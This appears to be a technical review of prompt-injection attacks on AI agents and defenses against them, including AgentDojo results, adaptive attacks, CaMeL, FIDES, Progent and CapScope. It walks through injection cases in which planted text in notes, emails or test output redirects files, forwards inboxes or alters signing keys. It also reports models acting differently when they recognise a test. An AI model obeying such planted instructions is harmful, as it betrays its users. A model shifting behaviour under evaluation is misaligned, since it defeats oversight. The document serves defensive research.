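- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
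- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and the attack has no harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An attack success rate means little without the other two. An agent that refuses every request has a rate of zero.

In 2024, the best models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack, and injections succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a detector lowered the injections' success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak ones couldn't complete the attacker's task even when they tried. That pattern hasn't held since, as developers have trained newer models to resist injections.

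Debenedetti and colleagues warned against using a fixed set of attacks because it is easy to build a defense that stops just those attacks. They designed AgentDojo to let researchers add new attacks aimed at a particular defense.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Many researchers used fixed attacks anyway. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, examined 12 published defenses, including StruQ. Some targeted prompt injection and others targeted jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. The defenses relied on careful prompts, extra training, separate detectors or checks that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero.

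Nasr and colleagues adapted known attacks to each defense and used much more computing power. Most of the defenses then failed more than 90% of the time. The researchers also held an online contest with over 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, their automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results don't predict how often a particular agent will be attacked successfully, because the attackers could try repeatedly and, against some detectors, see how confident the detector was. A stranger who sends one email to an unfamiliar system has neither advantage. The 12 defenses also faced different tests, so their rates can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, since they stop careless attackers.

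The study's main lesson is that testing a defense on old attacks shows only that it stops those attacks. Even when determined and creative attackers fail, the
 result shows only that they didn't find a way in. All 12 defenses were designed to control what the model would do or to detect when it had gone wrong. The study didn't test CaMeL's approach, which restricts from outside what a misled model can do.

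### Injection rates for the models of 2026

AI companies now publish injection tests in their system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. The best recent results show low attack success rates. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives results for coding agents under attacks that adapt to the model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures as robustness scores. The table converts these to attack success rates, assuming the score is the share of attacks that failed.

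| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The two companies used different attacks and tasks, so the table can't show whose model is safer. Comparing models from the same company is more useful. Anthropic's rate fell by about four fifths from one model to the next. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a test by the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next system card in September, noted a further improvement against indirect injection.

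OpenAI's two rates differ by a factor of almost 300, and agents mostly face the worse one. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reported that attacks on an earlier model succeeded more often through tools and outside content than when typed into the chat. This is expected because a model can simply reject a user's attempt to override the developer, but it still has to use the contents of an email that includes an attack.

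Attack success rates can also vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the TicketOracle experiment, but on LivePI, another test of indirect injection, 10.7% of attacks on it succeeded, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand. That was the lowest rate among the five models listed, and the highest was 29.6%. The overall rates include 15 cases in which the injection arrived through a group chat, and Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* shows that it succeeded every time against all five models. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a rate anywhere near 10% in that setting.

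Another example comes from the security company PromptArmor, which tests agents on long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its test as the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if that description is right, anyone who relied on the other tests would have seen no successful attacks on the model.

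### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds 2.87% of the time, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts. At 0.41%, the chance after 200 attempts is about 56%. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't. The true chance may be lower, because a task that resists one injection may resist similar ones, or higher, if the attacker learns from failures.

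The same percentage in two system cards could therefore measure very different things. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker who keeps trying could still have a good chance of success. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far safer than the calculation suggests.

Zero failures in testing doesn't mean the true failure rate is zero. If none of n random tests fails, the true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so after 200 clean tests it could still be as high as about 1.5%. This bound holds only if future attacks resemble the tested ones, and they may not, because attackers look for cases where the model fails instead of drawing messages at random from a researcher's collection.

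The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2, a model it released on November 9, 2026. In 43% of transcripts from a general behavior audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The audit wasn't an injection test, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changes behavior, or in which direction. A model might be more careful in a test than at work, or it might take more risks if it thinks nothing is real.

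A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### When a low rate may be enough

Whether a 1% attack success rate is acceptable depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and what one success is worth. Even 5% might be tolerable for a chatbot that can only look up concerts, but not for an agent that can transfer money. An attacker who doesn't need a particular victim can send the same email to a million people. If all their agents read it, a success rate of 0.41% means about 4,100 successful attacks.

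A low attack success rate is more useful when the damage is easy to undo, as with an agent that saves drafts instead of sending messages. It is also more useful when other protections fail for different reasons than the model does. With a read-only database account, for example, the model only has to resist attacks that the account would still allow.

David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. Each failure is a chance to catch the attacker, so even a low success rate can become a real obstacle. But this works only if the attacker practices on the monitored system. Zhang and colleagues practiced on an imitation instead, and an attacker could also use a publicly available commercial model.

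For cases where even a rare successful injection would be unacceptable, David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could have done without it, so the injection success rate would barely affect what the stranger can reach. Applied literally, the rule would also stop the agent from adding a meeting from that email to the user's calendar.

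## Experiments on separating the plan from untrusted data

Under the rule that came out of Willison's discussion with Bista, an agent loses most of its permissions once it has read a stranger's email. It could keep them if it fixed its plan before reading any outside text and could not change the plan afterward. Since 2023, several groups have designed agents that work this way. These groups expect injections to manipulate any model that reads outside text, so they let that model decide very little.

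### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two language models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. The controller runs the tools and passes results between the models.

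Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

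If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. But the email's author may have influenced every word of the summary, so the controller must not pass the summary to the privileged model either. Willison allows one exception, for answers the controller can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single mistake lets outside text reach the privileged model. It also treats everything the user types as trusted, including text that an attacker has persuaded the user to paste in.

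### The address in the meeting notes

The proposal also had a gap, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described two years later in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

The privileged model can plan this without seeing the notes. The assistant has to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. Nothing in the notes can add a step. However, the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and anyone who can edit them can plant an instruction to return a different address. The assistant then carries out the planned steps but sends the document to the attacker.

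Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that this flaw was new to him. Hardy's compiler had the same problem. It did what its developers intended, but with a name that came from the wrong person.

### CaMeL's program for Bob's document

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close the gap. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, a simplified version might look like this:

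```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The quarantined model answers the two questions, and its first answer must be formatted as an email address. CaMeL's custom interpreter runs the program line by line and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The program computes `address` and `name` from `notes`, so their tags list the meeting notes as a source. The tags on `document` include the people who have access to it.

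Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a short Python function. It might always allow reading the notes. A policy for sending email might require that the recipient is a trusted contact or already has access to everything in the message. If someone has planted an outside address in the notes, that address meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user.

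The same policy helps if the attacker plants the name of a different document, such as a list of salaries. Bob has no access to the list, so the assistant won't send it to him without asking. But if the attacker names another document that Bob is allowed to read, the policy allows the call and Bob gets the wrong file.

The case is harder if Bob works for another company and isn't yet a contact, because his real address then fails the check too. The user gets the same question about the real address as about a planted one, and can answer it reliably only if they know Bob's address.

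CaMeL uses the word "capability" differently from Hardy and Miller, for whom it means a reference that a program must hold to reach a resource. CaMeL's capabilities are tags attached to data and checked against a policy, which makes them closer to the labels in Denning's model.

CaMeL also runs Python written by a language model, as LangChain's calculator did, but in CaMeL the model writing the program hasn't read any untrusted data. CaMeL's interpreter goes through the program's syntax tree and runs only an allowlist of constructs, rather than passing the code to Python's exec function.

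However, the privileged model reads the tool descriptions, which CaMeL assumes are trustworthy. A poisoned description like the one Invariant Labs tested could influence the plan from the start.

### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with CaMeL and 84% without it. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which roughly tripled the price of running the model.

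The lack of successful attacks is better evidence for CaMeL's fixed plans than for its policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with every policy switched off on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, averaged over five models, and in 0.2% with it. Nothing checked recipients or account numbers in this test, so an attack like the one on Bob's document would have succeeded. AgentDojo therefore seems to contain few attacks that only supply a wrong value, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a set of policies works.

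The loss of utility varies with the tasks and the model. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, on multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models can evidently write better plans, but the loss for these two was still larger than the 7 points in the original AgentDojo results.

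Some of the extra work falls on developers. An ordinary agent receives a tool's result before it decides what to do with it, while CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for a result it never receives. Both research groups therefore had to add a full description of what each tool returns, which has to be done only once per tool.

The CaMeL paper says that the system doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain its policies. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they may start accepting all of them.

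The researchers also showed that information can leak through side channels. Suppose a program looks up a public web page only if a private message mentions a merger. The request contains none of the message's text, but the page's owner can learn about the merger from the request's arrival. This is an implicit flow in Denning's model.

Dividing the work between two models can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has the easier job, so a small model on the user's own computer might be able to do it. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the user's requests but none of the emails or files.

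### FIDES and its hidden variables

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program at the start. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that chooses one tool call at a time, as ordinary agents do. FIDES relies on labels to keep untrusted text from influencing those choices.

Every piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, as in the simple version of Denning's model. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

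{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One basic policy allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows a message only if all its recipients are allowed to read everything in it. Developers can combine these policies or relax them for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted message text.

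In an ordinary agent, one email from a stranger would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later payment. FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted parts of a tool's result in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. The model might see an email's date, for example, but not its subject or text. It can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, as in Willison's design. It can also read the variable, but this makes the conversation untrusted from then on.

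Between these options, the planning model can put a question about the variable to a quarantined model and limit the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues use a task close to the calendar request from the beginning of this report. The user asks the agent to read three emails and create an event if one of them proposes a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES hides their contents in variables.
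2. The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request. The software accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model opens this answer. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
4. The agent passes that variable to the calendar tool without opening it.

A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. That is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the agent act on the answer. The email senders can still control whether the answer is "yes". They also supply the event details, including the guest list unless the policy requires it to come from a trusted source.

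### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack in each of the benchmark's four settings, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test. The researchers left out injections they thought the benchmark had wrongly counted as successful.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
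|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack on both FIDES and the ordinary agent. FIDES's contribution was to complete more tasks with the checks on, about 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. It still completed fewer tasks than an agent without checks. Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% for the unprotected GPT-4o agent to 50% for FIDES.

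Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o confused variable names or opened a variable unnecessarily. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and in the travel setting o1 raised FIDES's completion rate from 41% to 68%.

The test was easier than real use in one respect. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labeling its own data doesn't know which fields an attacker will choose. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployable version of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, whereas an allowlist would treat it as untrusted.

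The test also didn't limit the form of answers, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need such limits, so the results don't show how well the yes-or-no method works. Like CaMeL, FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the order or choice of tool calls.

### Six patterns and what each leaves open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. The patterns overlap, and they include the dual-LLM design and CaMeL.

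| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Text in the results can't influence the agent. A hostile user can still choose any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the text of an email |
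| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document. A false invoice can pass as a real one |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles outside data only by name, and a quarantined model reads it | The values behind the names, such as Bob's address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The values in the program, and which of its branches runs |
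| Context minimization | The agent turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message before it writes a reply | The query. Text in the query's results can also influence the reply |

Whether the pattern is safe can depend on the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe. The assistant puts Doe's address into the plan before it reads the calendar, so an injection in the calendar can change the text of the email but not where it goes. In the request about Bob's document, the address comes from the notes, so an injection there could change the recipient too. A developer therefore has to check, for each argument, whether the plan fixes it before the agent reads any outside text.

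The patterns work by ruling out some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply them to ten applications, and the narrow ones are the easiest to protect. A customer service chatbot that only links to orders and settings pages can use an action selector. Of the six patterns, they recommend only the dual-LLM pattern for a software engineering agent. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

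### A fixed plan and a wrong value

CaMeL gives an agent much of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database. The database parses the query before it receives the visitor's password, and the interpreter has the whole program before it receives Bob's address, so neither value can change the structure of the query or program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds further checks to CaMeL, similarly states that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable.

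The comparison fails in two respects, the second more important for security. A developer writes a query once and can test it, while the privileged model writes a new program for every request and sometimes gets it wrong. Also, unlike a database handling a password, the quarantined model has to interpret the notes to find an address, so text anywhere in them can affect which address it returns.

A wrong value can also do harm without any injection. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank account chosen by an attacker. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, a false account number on the invoice is enough to redirect the money, even though the plan is correct and the quarantined model copies the number accurately.

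Parameterised queries leave the same kind of gap, which is why a query that looks up a customer's order also needs a condition on the order's owner. CaMeL's policies serve the same purpose as that condition. They can compare a recipient with a list of contacts, or an account number with earlier payments to the same company. When a supplier is new, there are no earlier payments to compare the account number with.

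Separating the plan from the data at least makes it possible to require that email recipients be trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL formally and shows that an address extracted from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label when it reaches the email tool. In an ordinary agent, everything the model writes after reading the email gets that label, so the rule would block every message, even one to an address that the user had typed. CaMeL can distinguish the two addresses, so the rule can block the extracted one and still allow the one the user typed.

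### Instructions from one agent to another

This protection can disappear when agents delegate tasks to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents and ran CaMeL on each of them. A user asked the main agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The main agent got the applications from a database agent, had them summarized, and wrote a request to a notification agent, which could send Slack messages and email.

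The main agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted data within its own program. But it pasted the summary into the sentence it sent as a request to the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as an instruction from its user. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applications to an outsider, so the notification agent's privileged model included that step in its plan.

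Second-order SQL injection works in the same way, when a program reads a safely stored name from a database and pastes it into a new query. The solution is similar too. In an extended version called multi-CaMeL, an agent's request has two separate parts:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary}
)
```

The receiving agent's privileged model sees only the message and the variable names. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the main agent can't paste in the summary by mistake.

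In the researchers' AgentDojo tests, every attack that still succeeded against ordinary CaMeL had crossed between agents in this way. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in 949 cases for each of the five models. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the professional tasks was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models.

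GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in these tests even without CaMeL, so the benchmark couldn't show any benefit from CaMeL for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 resists attacks in general, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

### When the next step is in the text

All these designs have trouble with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to run a set of tests and fix whatever fails. The agent can plan to run the tests and read the error messages, but the right change to the code depends on those messages.

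Researchers disagree about how many of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to adapt to the data it reads. Costa and colleagues' classification implies that about 20 are data-dependent, meaning that no single sequence of tool calls and final answer would work for all possible data. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 that require an agent to plan as it goes. By either count, an agent that keeps to its first plan can do well on most of the benchmark.

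Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that require the agent to replan along the way. Each task contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish it.

Without any defense, GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, GPT-4o and the three other models in the main comparison completed none of the tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded. A system called DRIFT also begins with a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it. With DRIFT, GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, and fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded.

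CaMeL scored zero partly because the researchers chose only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly. The setup may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies written for each setting. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which is how CaMeL normally deals with a call that fails a policy. The result shows that CaMeL can't handle such tasks without being adapted to them, but it doesn't show how well a carefully adapted version could do.

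### Plans with many branches

One adaptation is to plan in advance for everything that might reasonably happen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such agents normally look at the screen before every action, so planning without seeing it would seem unlikely to work.

In this system, the privileged model writes its plan as a program with many conditional branches. At each branch, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another call checks whether the description matches a condition included in the plan, such as a notice asking the user to accept cookies. The check returns yes or no, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. An average plan had about 40 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly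 half of each plan consisted of alternatives that never ran.

Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed and gave them to a version that separated the plan from untrusted data. The protected version completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) when it could make five attempts at each. The second figure assumes that something can recognize the successful attempt and discard the others.

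The privileged model's prompt made a large difference. Of 60 easier tasks, the agent completed 11 within three attempts with a generic prompt, and 35 with detailed guidance on how to check the screen and recover from common problems. This is another reason to be cautious about CaMeL's result of zero in Li and colleagues' tests.

Writing one long plan also used far fewer tokens than planning step by step. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

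However, the added branches give an attacker more opportunities. Outside text can't add an action to the plan, but it can influence which planned action runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan contained a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and ended up on the attacker's website.

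Neither comparing the screen with the page's underlying code nor asking a second model to check the first reliably stopped the attacks without also blocking legitimate actions. A policy would also be of little use here, because a click at a given point on the screen can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file.

### Asking the user, or choosing from a list

An agent can also stop and ask a person when it needs to act on what it has read. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot already ask for approval before many actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this changes how we should judge the drawbacks of these designs. A fair comparison should therefore count how often each agent has to ask, as well as how many tasks it completes.

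The PRUDENTIA agent is built on FIDES. Its planning model receives the policies and information about which data is untrusted, so it can look for a plan that complies with the policies. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, for example, the agent can ask once whether the user trusts the email and then treat its contents as trusted, instead of requesting approval for each task.

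The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini completed without asking for any approval.

| Agent | Completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% |
| The same agent, asking only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over the whole benchmark (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

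No real users took part, so the researchers counted the questions and assumed that a person would have said yes. That is reasonable in a test without attacks, but each answer matters more with endorsement. If the email contains an eleventh job where the user doesn't look, a single yes approves that too. Separate requests for each job would have shown it to a user who was still reading them.

*Kaer* (November 2026) works without human involvement and limits what the planner can learn. It is meant for systems in which a planner gives work to other agents, any of which may be malicious. When a step fails, the agent can report the problem only by choosing from a list of failure conditions that the developers fixed before deployment, and the planner revises the plan using only that choice. This extends FIDES's restricted answers from single questions to the whole plan. A malicious agent can still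 report the wrong condition, which is another case of branch steering, and a failure that the developers didn't foresee isn't on the list. For the coding agent with its failing tests, a condition such as "test failed" would be safe to report, but the planner would have to fix the code without knowing what the error message said.

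## Experiments on limiting what each tool call may do

CaMeL and FIDES are designed to keep outside text away from the planning model. Other designs let the planning model read everything, including the error message from a failing test, but limit what its tool calls can do. The model may still follow a planted instruction, but the resulting call fails unless the agent already has permission for it. The protection depends on how narrow the permissions are and who grants them.

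### A folder handle in place of a path

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to rewrite a project's documentation. An ordinary file tool takes a path, so both of these calls are valid:

```
write_file(path="/work/project/docs/intro.md", text="...")
write_file(path="/work/payroll/march.csv", text="...")
```

A program can compare each path with an allowlist, but it has to interpret the path exactly as the operating system does. Alternatively, the framework can open the docs folder before the model starts and keep a handle to it, much like a Unix file descriptor. The tool then needs only a file name:

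```
docs.write(name="intro.md", text="...")
```

The model can no longer write a call that overwrites the payroll file, because the name field accepts only a single file name, with no slashes or references to a parent folder, and no other field holds a location. Semantic Kernel's download function, the subject of CVE-2026-25592, could not have saved a file outside its download folder if it had worked this way.

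A language model produces only text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference. The framework holds the reference, and the word "docs" in the model's output selects it, much as a number selects a capability in Dennis and Van Horn's design. If a planted instruction makes the model write "payroll" instead, the framework finds no reference with that name.

*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that extend themselves, which builds this idea into the types of its programming language. Only the module that defines a permission token can create one, and the type for file paths only allows paths within the agent's folders. The system also withholds any tool that the agent's tokens don't cover, so a forbidden tool is "absent rather than refused". One check still happens when the tool runs, because a file inside the folder may be a symbolic link to a location outside it. *Tracking Capabilities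 for Safer Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that act by writing programs. A type checker tracks which parts of a program can reach each capability and ensures that none reach the tool that consults a second language model.

Both systems are close to capabilities in the strict sense, because the reference to a resource carries the right to use it. But a folder handle protects the payroll file only if the agent's other tools are equally limited. An agent with an unrestricted command shell could still overwrite the file. The handle also doesn't protect the documentation, since a planted instruction could cause the agent to fill it with false information.

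### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps ordinary tools and checks each call against a policy. A rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message and can try something else.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy allows only a search for that email:

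```
allow search_emails   if sender = "alice" and subject = "To do"
```

The list turns out to ask for a summary of the 20 latest emails, posted to the user's own Slack account. The agent needs more permissions for this, and once it has looked up the account name, the policy can be quite specific:

```
allow read_emails     if recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  if to = "alice"
```

One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

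A language model writes these policies. It produces the first one from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. After a tool call, the model first decides whether the policy may need an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

That result may contain an attack, so Progent doesn't trust the proposal. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

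A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. If so, the update needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Updates that only narrow permissions take effect automatically. For example, restricting Slack messages to one recipient is automatic, but adding the Slack tool needs approval, as would adding the email tool on the attacker's behalf.

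Progent uses access rules, which Shi and colleagues describe as privilege control rather than capabilities. The model still writes a recipient's name as text, and a separate policy determines whether the agent may use it.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. A simpler defense that removed whole tools and ignored their arguments stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate tasks.

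These tests automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The rule that permissions can't grow without approval therefore had no effect on the results, which mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies. The first policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The rate was zero when a reviewer rejected unsuitable permissions.

Progent can't stop an attack that needs only permitted tool calls, such as text that steers the agent toward one legitimate hotel instead of another. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests.

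### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

A policy for a whole task has to allow everything that any part of the task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix failing login tests. The agent delegates to a runner, which runs the tests, and a patcher, which edits the code. The test output contains a planted request to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file, which would let an attacker forge logins. The task policy has to let the patcher edit source files, so it also lets the runner make this change.

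Their system, CapScope, gives each agent its own permissions. Before anyone opens a file, a separate model call sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a fixed limit for the whole task. When the main agent delegates, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, and CapScope drops any that go beyond the limit. A permission with condition φ′ fits within one with condition φ if

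φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for all arguments a

Write permission can thus be narrowed from the whole source folder to a single file, but it can't be widened from a file to the folder. The runner may read and run the tests but has no write permission, so the planted edit fails.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repair tasks with the model Qwen 3.5 Flash. They planted instructions in five kinds of text, including project documentation, source comments and test output. Each row of the table covers 75 runs.

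| Permissions | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the user's rights | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| A fixed blocklist for every task | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The blocklist was almost useless because it banned familiar dangers, such as access to password files, while the planted instructions asked for things a developer might plausibly do in the project. With CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so most of the improvement came from the permission check rather than the model's caution.

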